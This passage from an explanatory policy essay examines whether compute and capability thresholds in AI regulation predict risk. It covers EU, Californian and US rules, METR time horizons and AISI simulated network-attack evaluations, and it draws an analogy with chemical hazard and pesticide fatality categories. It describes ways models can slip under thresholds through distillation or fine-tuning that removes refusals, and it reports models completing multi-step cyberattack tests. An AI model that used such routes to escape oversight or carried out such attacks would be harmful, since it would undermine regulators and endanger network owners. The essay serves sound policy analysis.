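Congress may still override both states. A bipartisan draft from June would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, four named companies would have faced audits twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). At the end of November, Congress was still considering a federal minimum standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

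### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The usual formula is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words in its training data. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does roughly twice as much work to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which brings the total to six operations.

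A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU line. A hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU line but below the American one. With that much data, a model crosses the EU line at about 111 billion parameters and the American line at about 1.1 trillion. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross the EU line if it were trained on 24 trillion tokens. The larger model resembles Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which the research group Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

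Compute appeals to regulators because it gives early warning and can be measured. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives the EU's reasoning that developers allocate computing resources well in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. A capability test cannot give that much warning because it needs a model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, adds that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute and that data centre operators may be able to verify a developer's figure. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need many advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cautions that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, exactly how much compute they use.

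Compute has also tracked general ability fairly well. Epoch tested this by hiding the known training compute of several language models and estimating it from their scores on standard tests. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, for models whose actual compute differed by a factor of about fifty. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a small model from a giant one, but they can't reliably sort models close to a legal threshold. The tests also measured abilities such as scientific knowledge and reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about whether compute predicts harm.

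Compute thresholds have another advantage over capability tests because they do not depend on a list of dangers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that evaluations of dangerous capabilities cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. A tester who checks only whether a model helps with weapons and hacking will not find other dangers. If larger models are more likely to have unexpected abilities, a compute threshold will select them for attention even if no test covers those abilities.

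### Where the proxy slips

The current debate began with two papers from 2024. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developments since then have added evidence for her objection.

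Training has become more efficient. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take 10²⁵ in 2025 and half that in 2026. By 2026, an equally capable model would therefore fall below the EU threshold.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. It would raise the 70-billion-parameter model's total from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to at most about 6.4 × 10²⁴, but it could still teach the model a dangerous skill or stop it from refusing requests.

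In distillation, a small model is trained on the answers of a large one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the small model trains on 15 trillion tokens in total, its training uses another 2.7 × 10²⁴. The EU's recital includes synthetic data generation in the total, which comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴, still only about a third of the EU threshold. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the large model, though part of the small model's ability comes from that training.

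Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers. For example, letting a model attempt a problem several times raises its chance of success without changing its training compute. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch declined to infer their training compute from their test scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold. It thinks the smaller ones, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, probably fall below 10²⁵.

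*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to answer a query. This would be a better measure of what a model can do but a worse legal test, because the user often decides how long the model works on an answer. The same model would have a different score for each customer, and nobody could know its highest score in advance.

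Compute thresholds also miss small specialised models, such as biological design tools. These tools predict or propose proteins and genetic sequences, some of which could be dangerous. Epoch looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none that developers had disclosed. Lowering the threshold would not cover these tools, because the EU rules apply only to general-purpose models and California's definition requires a broad data set and "generality of output". A tool built only to design proteins could use 10²⁷ operations and still fall outside both.

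A model can also exceed a compute threshold without being especially dangerous. Epoch believes that the video generators Sora and Veo 2 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Video takes a lot of computing, but using it to render convincing waves doesn't make a model better at cyberattacks. The California report says that models for different media use vastly different amounts of compute, and that compute doesn't account for how people distribute and adopt a model. It advises against using compute alone.

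### More models above, better models below

By mid-2025, Epoch had estimated that 33 models were at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated that another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule out that they were above it. Outsiders could not confidently classify those 22, but the developers presumably could, since they know how many chips they used and for how long, and the EU can demand the records. Compute thresholds can therefore be applied more reliably than the biology tests that left Anthropic in its zone of ambiguity.

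The number of models above the 10²⁵ threshold is growing fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The number above the American threshold of 10²⁶ is following a few years behind. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to have passed 10²⁶ is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch's central forecast is about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

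Some models below the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP perform like models above it. In Epoch's test, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but scored as if it had used 1.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model with more than four times its compute. Part of this is noise, since the largest Llama 3 model scored as if it had used less compute than it had. But an efficient developer can match the ability of a model above the line while staying below it, and these examples are from 2024.

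These two trends call for opposite changes to the law. If the EU wants to single out the most advanced models, as its definition of high-impact capabilities implies, it should raise the threshold. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch's estimate, and Grok-3 used more than twenty times as much, so a new model with GPT-4's compute is now far from the frontier. But if the EU wants to cover every model that can do a given amount of damage, it should lower the threshold, because that level of ability now takes less compute. Under the recital, the threshold should change with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but the text doesn't specify whether it should rise or fall.

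The case for raising the threshold is stronger if society adapts. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions adaptation as a reason the list of covered models may change. Once a hundred models can write convincing phishing emails and companies have improved their defences, the next such model adds little risk. That argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because defences take longer to build and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

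### A filter, if something follows it

Most of these objections matter less if compute is only a first filter. Suppose five of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 40 models, including four of the dangerous ones. The threshold is a very poor measure of danger, since 36 of the 40 are harmless, but it is still useful as a filter because inspectors can find four dangerous models by examining 40 instead of 1,000. Developers of the harmless models lose little if a quick inspection can clear them. The more serious problem is the fifth dangerous model, which regulators need some other way to catch.

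Defenders of compute thresholds mostly see them as a way to decide which models need closer scrutiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes thresholds that can trigger an audit or a risk assessment before training starts, while leaving low-risk projects alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use capability tests to adjust the threshold over time. Even *Beyond Training* (2026), which is mainly about what thresholds miss after training, accepts them as a "useful pre-screen".

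The AI Act comes fairly close to this on paper. Providers can seek an exception for a harmless model above the line, and officials can add a dangerous one below it. But unless the provider of a model above the line wins an exception, it must reduce risks, secure the model and report incidents, as well as accept closer study. And officials can add a model below the line only if they notice it, and its provider doesn't have to notify them. The relevant evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the forecasts for 2028 are right and the unit doesn't grow, each person will have three to nine models above the line to oversee, before anyone searches below it. Providers do the first round of testing themselves, which lightens the unit's load but leaves much of the filtering to the companies under scrutiny.

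California separates the two stages more cleanly. Compute determines who is a frontier developer, and those with enough revenue to count as large then use their own capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and would only have to publish a report with its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The law would not require it to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford an assessment, but a very weak guide to which models need one. New York has now adopted the same approach.

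SB 53 also has no procedure for covering a dangerous model below the compute threshold or exempting a harmless one above it. The legislature knew about the first gap, since its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that addressing this may require another law.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions to keep them focused on the frontier. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It is not required to consider how well the threshold predicts harm. The EU set a harder standard, since its recital says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities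 and of the associated systemic risk.

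## Does risk jump at a capability level or rise gradually?

Models on either side of a tier boundary face different rules, whether a company sets the boundary by capability or a legislature sets it by compute. If harm jumps at some level of capability, a boundary there marks a real change, and evidence can show whether it is in the right place. If harm rises smoothly, the boundary is a convention, like a speed limit. A limit of 50 miles per hour may be a good law, but no experiment could show that 50 is the correct number, because a car at 51 is hardly more dangerous than one at 49.

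### Poisons with and without a safe dose

Toxicologists have long worked with both risks that jump at a threshold and risks that rise gradually. The body turns a small part of each dose of the painkiller paracetamol into a toxic by-product, which the liver neutralises with glutathione. An overdose uses up the glutathione, and the by-product then starts to kill liver cells. Because the mechanism behind this threshold is known, a regulator can set a limit well below it and reasonably call lower doses safe.

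Regulators instead assume that the risk from ionising radiation is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero, because damage to the DNA of a single cell could in principle start a cancer. If 100 units cause cancer in one person in 1,000, they would expect 10 units to cause it in one person in 10,000. Under this assumption, any limit above zero allows some harm, so someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

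Data alone often can't settle which pattern applies. If none of 50 animals falls ill at a certain dose, the true rate of illness could still be about 6%, because at that rate about one such study in twenty would find no illness. Thresholds also vary between individuals. People with less glutathione suffer liver damage at lower doses, so the number of people harmed can rise gradually with the dose even if each person has a sharp threshold. AI may follow the same pattern, with each harmful task becoming possible fairly suddenly, but different tasks at different levels of capability.

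### Why long tasks become possible quickly

If an attack has 20 necessary steps, and a model gets one try at each and independently succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p²⁰. That is about 1% when the model is 80% reliable per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Testers who checked only whole attacks would therefore see a nearly harmless model become a dangerous one, even though it was already good at single steps and got only somewhat better at them.

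Even this rise takes time, because going from 95% to 99% reliability per step means eliminating four errors out of five. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every six months. The chance of completing the attack, measured every six months, would be 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. That is fast, but people could easily disagree about when in those two years the model became dangerous.

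The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot retry and has no help. The table shows the results without those assumptions, and the results when targets vary in difficulty.

| Chance of success when each step is | 50% reliable | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, one try at each | below 0.001% | 1% | 36% | 82% |
| 20 steps, up to three tries at each | 7% | 85% | 99.8% | above 99.9% |
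| An expert does 15 steps without error, the model does five | 3% | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| Average over attacks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps | 0.8% | 11% | 46% | 84% |

With three tries per step, the chance of success still climbs from 1% to 82%, but the climb starts at a much lower reliability per step and spans a range twice as wide as before, from about 41% to 79%. A model that would almost never complete the attack in one pass may already be dangerous to a target that lets it keep trying.

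Retries help only if the attacker can tell that a step has failed and can try again without losing much. In the Axios article "New OpenAI models likely pose 'high' cybersecurity risk, company says," OpenAI's Fouad Matin argues that defenders would easily catch attacks that depend on long periods of trial and error. A failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks of work and scarce materials. The steep single-try curve may therefore describe biological weapons, or attacks on closely monitored networks, better than attacks on poorly monitored computers.

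Steps also differ in difficulty. If 19 of the 20 steps are 99.9% reliable and the other is hard, the chance of completing the attack is about 98% of the chance of completing the hard step. Doubling that step's reliability from 10% to 20% doubles the attack's chance of success, so the attack becomes possible as suddenly or as gradually as its hardest step does.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

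A few years ago, researchers debated whether model abilities appear suddenly or gradually. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

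Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden jump in the score, as in the 20-step attack. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, performance rose smoothly.

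Tests that give partial credit can reveal that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, which makes a surprise less likely. But many attacks do no harm unless every step succeeds, just as a burglar who opens four of five locks steals nothing. For those attacks, an all-or-nothing score reflects the harm more closely, even if the skill behind it grows smoothly.

### Gradual averages and sudden passes

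METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can handle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023, though it corrected an error in its method in March. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

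That is very fast, but success on tasks of a given length still rises gradually. METR fits each model's results with the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.56. If later models have a similar β and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, average success on tasks of a fixed length will take about 28 months to climb from 10% to 90%. If tasks were chains of equal, independent steps, the climb would take only about 16 months.

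The real curve is flatter partly because tasks that take a person equally long may not be equally hard for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, only about 3% would have had the same result every time. This suggests that as models improve, their success rate on a given task can rise from zero to 100% fairly quickly, but at different times for different tasks, so the average rises slowly. It also means that retries are less useful than the table implies, since a model will fail some tasks however often it tries.

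A jump in the time horizon may also reflect the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

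Broader measures show one clear break, when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress. Two straight lines best described the trend on three of them, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models that was two to three times as steep.

According to Epoch AI, the leading score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 6 points a year before the break and has risen by 14 a year since. The trend lines for the two periods are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, so the jump equaled roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

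Models' cybersecurity skills have improved more abruptly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that average success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on a capture-the-flag test, in which a model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Matin attributed the growing cyber risk mainly to models' ability to work for longer. Persistence can raise such a score substantially. If each of GPT-5's attempts at a problem had an independent 27% chance of success, five attempts at every problem would have given it a score of about 79%.

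The sharpest changes appear in simulated attacks on whole networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally reliable, an increase in per-step reliability from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the success rate, though ten runs are too few to rule out luck.

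AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Sol came out in July, and OpenAI was already testing Astra in early August. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes came with its safeguards off, no security team watching and a setup error that gave it a head start. Even so, the result is strong evidence that models can go from failing at a long attack to completing it reliably from one model to the next.

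A sudden gain in capability may not cause a sudden rise in harm. Real networks vary in their defences, so a model that suddenly masters one kind of defence will still fail against others, and total harm may rise in many small steps. Results on tidy tests may also overstate how well models do ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

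### When a boundary marks something real

The strongest argument for a natural boundary is that a bottleneck can keep most people from attempting an attack. Suppose a model can do 19 of an attack's 20 steps and the last one needs an expert. Only experts can use the model to complete the attack. Once the model can do the last step too, the pool of possible attackers grows from, say, a few thousand specialists to anyone with an account. A slight improvement in the model could therefore multiply the number of attempts and the expected harm.

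Company thresholds that refer to novices, or to attacks without human intervention, are meant to mark changes of this kind. They are easier to defend than a cutoff at 70% on a benchmark, because someone can explain what changes at the threshold and look for evidence of it. The change still happens over a range of capability, since novices differ in skill and a model may need help with some targets but not others.

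There is much less reason to think that Anthropic's research threshold, which depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in pace, marks a natural boundary. METR investigated the company's pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate as about double, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

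Doubling the pace of AI progress has no known effect that a 1.8-fold increase would not have. Automated research could have a real tipping point if each improvement in AI led to a larger one, much as an epidemic takes off once each patient infects more than one other person. But the location of that point would depend on how much each improvement contributes to the next, and the pace of progress could double well before or well after it.

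If harm rises smoothly with capability, evidence can show how much risk would remain below a proposed boundary, but choosing among boundaries depends on how bad it would be to set one too high or too low.

### How long models stay in a band

Even a well-placed boundary is useful only while new models fall on both sides of it. If a band covers a k-fold range of task lengths and the horizon doubles every d months, the leading models cross the band in d × log₂(k) months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, so a tenfold band would last about 27 months. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months shortens that to 16 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change. At METR's latest doubling rate for software tasks, a tenfold band would last a year.

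Measurement error can amount to a good part of that year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would place a model about four months too early or too late. Tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

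OpenAI's models have moved up its cyber tiers at a similar speed, with less than seven months between the first High rating and Astra's Critical rating. The company has no level above Critical, so if Astra's successors are also rated Critical, the tiers will no longer distinguish between OpenAI's leading models, however much their capabilities differ. An annual review, like the one California requires for its definitions, may also come too late, because at METR's latest pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

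## Do chemical hazard categories predict poisoning?

Capability tiers for AI are about three years old, too new to have much of a track record. Regulators have sorted chemicals into hazard bands for far longer. Researchers have repeated the underlying tests to see whether a chemical lands in the same band twice, and they have compared the bands with what happened to people the chemicals poisoned.

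### Five categories and their labels

The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) is a set of rules that countries can adopt into law. Governments requested it at a UN conference in 1992, and the first version appeared in 2003. The GHS grades acute toxicity, which is harm from a single or short exposure, by the LD50, the single dose per kilogram of body weight expected to kill half of the test animals. A lower LD50 means a more poisonous chemical. The table shows the cut-offs for swallowed chemicals from UNECE (2009), the UN commission that publishes the system, and the label wording from FAO's *Assigning hazard categories*.

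| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Categories 1 and 2 have the same wording, so confusing them makes no difference to someone reading the label. The cutoff at 300 matters more because the signal word changes there from "Warning" to "Danger".

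The cut-offs are partly a matter of convention. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets its cut-offs at 50, 500 and 5,000, so a chemical with an LD50 of 400 is in the second most severe of four EPA categories but the fourth most severe of five GHS categories. EU law, as reproduced in REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*, leaves out Category 5. A chemical with an LD50 of 3,000 therefore needs a warning about swallowing in a country that has adopted all five categories, but not in the EU. The GHS allows such differences only at the mild end, because a country that adopts one category must also adopt every more severe one.

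None of these categories is meant to forecast how many people a chemical will poison. The United Nations text gives the formula "hazard × exposure = risk" and leaves risk assessment to national authorities. It justifies labelling by hazard on the practical grounds that there are too many chemicals to regulate one by one, but people who know a chemical's hazards can take precautions that suit their own workplace. Exposure depends on details that a factory manager knows and an international body doesn't, such as whether the room is ventilated and whether the staff wear gloves. Similarly, patients don't get a GHS label on their pills, because a drug regulator has already judged the risk of the prescribed dose.

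### Would a second test give the same category?

Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, collected rat oral toxicity results from several large databases. For the 2,441 chemicals with at least two different results (7,574 results in all), they calculated that a second study had, on average, about a 60% chance of putting a chemical in the same GHS category as the first.

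| Category in the first study | Second study agrees | Second study finds it more toxic | Second study finds it less toxic | Second study is on the same side of the 300 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | – | 47% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 90% |
| 3 | 62% | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 66% | 12% | 22% | 88% |
| 5 (here, everything above 2,000) | 75% | 25% | – | 99% |

Of the 2,441 chemicals, 969 had results in more than one category, including 33 with results in three categories and two with results in four. The most extreme case was a metal compound with LD50s of 4.67 and 1,560. Its container would be labeled "Fatal if swallowed" based on one laboratory's result and "Harmful if swallowed" based on the other's.

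Most disagreements were much smaller. When the first study put a chemical in Category 3, the second put it in Category 2, 3 or 4 about 98% of the time. The categories are therefore fairly reliable for ranking chemicals that differ widely in toxicity, but unreliable for chemicals near a boundary. The signal word is more reliable than the category, though for chemicals first placed in Category 3, about three in ten repeat studies would change "Danger" to "Warning".

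When a second study disagreed about a very toxic chemical, it usually found the chemical less toxic. One likely reason is that very toxic chemicals are rare. Suppose 100 chemicals belong in Category 2 and 1,000 in Category 3, and one test in ten puts a chemical in the wrong one of the two. Category 2 will contain 90 chemicals that belong there and 100 that don't, so fewer than half of the Category 2 results will be right even though 90% of all the tests were. The same would happen to any top AI tier that few models belong in.

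### The number is better than the category

Sorting the results into categories makes the test look less reliable than it is. The LD50s that Karmaus and colleagues collected ranged from 0.02 to 10,000 mg/kg, and repeat results for the same chemical were close together relative to that range. Individual results correlated strongly with each chemical's median (r² = 0.93), though this slightly overstates the agreement because each result also helped to determine the median. A toxicologist learns a good deal from knowing that a chemical's LD50 is about 290 mg/kg, but someone who knows only that it is in Category 3 can't tell it from a chemical at 60 and may think it very different from one at 310.

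To quantify the uncertainty, Karmaus and colleagues measured how far each chemical's results typically strayed from their median, then multiplied a representative value of these deviations by 2.5, a common rule for spotting outliers. The resulting margin was ±0.24 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, equivalent to dividing or multiplying a result by about 1.74. A result of 200 mg/kg therefore has a range of roughly 115 to 348 mg/kg. Although 200 is well inside Category 3, the range extends past the 300 mg/kg boundary into Category 4.

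The narrower a category is relative to the margin, the more often this happens. Category 3 runs from 50 to 300, which is 0.78 units on the logarithmic scale. The margins of 0.24 at each end take up 0.48 of that, so if results were spread evenly on this scale, about 62% of those in Category 3 would lie within the margin of a boundary. The figure is 58% for Category 4 and 48% for Category 2, which covers a tenfold range. Category 5 covers only a 2.5-fold range, so every result in it is within the margin of a boundary. A chemical in the middle of Category 5 on this scale, at about 3,160, could plausibly belong in Category 4 or in no category at all.

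The way Karmaus and colleagues cleaned their data may have made agreement look worse. The databases often didn't show whether two identical results came from two studies or from one study entered twice, so the team kept only one of them. If three laboratories had each found a chemical's LD50 to be "above 2,000", the chemical would have been left with a single result and dropped from the comparison, even though the laboratories agreed. Some entries may also have been borrowed from similar chemicals rather than tested independently, which could make agreement look better, although the team could not prove this had happened. The true rate of agreement may well be above 60%, but nobody can calculate it from these records.

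Karmaus and colleagues could not trace the disagreements to the chemicals' structure, physical properties or uses. They concluded that the likely cause was differences between animals or in how laboratories run the test. They cite a compound that was over 400 times as toxic to one strain of rat as to another, and research in which moving cages to another room changed the animals' physiology. The official test guidelines fix the species and the route of exposure but leave laboratories some freedom over strain and other details. AI testers have similar freedom in choosing prompts and tools.

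### Fewer bands, more agreement

*Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, 2026) drew on 27 earlier publications to extend the question to other kinds of animal test. Agreement rarely exceeded 75% and was generally higher in schemes with fewer categories.

Repeated tests for eye and skin irritation agreed best on chemicals that caused severe damage or none. In one large analysis of eye tests, 94% of "not classified" results and 73% of results in the most severe category were the same when the test was repeated, but only 33% and 16% were in the two milder categories. When other researchers merged those two categories, agreement for the combined category was 71% in one data set and 88% in another.

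Merging bands can't be a complete answer, because part of the improvement in agreement comes from chance. Two assessors who guess at random between two equally common categories will agree half the time, but with four categories they will agree only a quarter of the time. With one category they would always agree, but the scheme would be useless. Having fewer categories also doesn't always increase agreement. For skin allergies, a five-category analysis found 80% agreement on harmless chemicals, while a three-category analysis found 52%. Karmaus thinks that different ways of selecting and counting the studies may explain the gap.

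PETA Science Consortium International, which promotes alternatives to animal testing, paid for part of this review, so it had an interest in showing that animal tests are unreliable. The review is still fairly restrained. According to the review, variable results do not make a test invalid, since living things vary. A noisy test can still be right on average. Even perfect repeatability would not show that a rat test measures the right thing, because that depends on how well it predicts poisoning in people.

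### From rats to hospital patients

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts pesticides into five hazard classes of its own. The most dangerous products go into class Ia and the next most dangerous into Ib. Class II is for moderate hazards, class III is for slight ones, and class U is for products that probably pose no acute hazard. Like the GHS categories, these classes are based mainly on LD50s in rats. Regulators use them to decide which products to restrict, and the usual advice to governments is to withdraw class I products first.

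Two studies from Sri Lanka compared the classes with human outcomes. Both followed patients admitted to hospital after pesticide self-poisoning, then a leading cause of death among young adults in much of rural Asia. *Acute Human Lethal Toxicity of Agricultural Pesticides* (Dawson, Eddleston and colleagues, 2010) covered 9,302 patients at two hospitals between 2002 and 2008, about one in ten of whom died. Within class II alone, the share of patients who died ranged from zero for some products to about 43% for another.

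*Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Buckley, Fahim and colleagues, 2021) extended the research to nine hospitals and to the end of 2019. Of the 34,902 patients, who included those in the earlier study, 2,299 died. The table gives the range in each class for products with at least ten admissions.

| WHO class | Lowest and highest case fatality of any product |
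|---|---|
| Ia, extremely hazardous | 0% (all products) |
| Ib, highly hazardous | 0–10.5% |
| II, moderately hazardous | 0–41.8% |
| III, slightly hazardous | 0–12.5% |
| U, unlikely to present acute hazard | 0–5.9% |

These ranges overlap almost completely, and the highest fatality is in the middle class, so the classes don't separate products well. Some of the overlap is noise. When none of ten patients dies, the true fatality could still be as high as 31%, which makes many of the zeros weak evidence of low fatality. But the top of the class II range comes from more than a thousand patients, and one class Ib product with even more patients had a fatality of only about 2%, a gap too large to be chance.

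Research from other countries has found a similar pattern. *Case Fatality as an Indicator for the Human Toxicity of Pesticides* (Moebus and Boedeker, 2021) reviewed 67 publications from 20 countries, covering 66 active ingredients. Only about a third of the ingredients with a case fatality above 20% were in class I. Two others were in the class for products unlikely to present an acute hazard, though the case fatality for one of them was based on a single patient.

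Dawson and colleagues found that three class II products accounted for 17.6% of admissions but 47% of deaths. A government that followed the classes and restricted only class I would have left all three on sale. In the terms used for AI tiers, the top band had poor coverage because much of the harm came from products outside it.

### Why the classes missed dangerous products

Rats and people process some poisons differently. For example, rodents break down one major group of insecticides better than people do, so a rat test can make those products look safer for humans than they are.

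The classes also describe the active ingredient rather than the product people are exposed to. Manufacturers mix the ingredient with solvents and sell it at different strengths. Dawson and colleagues attribute the class Ib product's low fatality to its weak formulation. Buckley and colleagues report that fatality from another product fell from about 50% to 23% after the manufacturer changed the formula and regulators lowered the permitted strength, although the active ingredient, and therefore its class, stayed the same.

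Case fatality also depends partly on how well the hospital can treat the patient. Rats in an LD50 test get no treatment, and treatment works much better for some poisons than for others. Dawson and colleagues found an unexpectedly high death rate for one product whose effects doctors should have been able to treat, and they attributed it partly to missing equipment and difficulties with the antidote.

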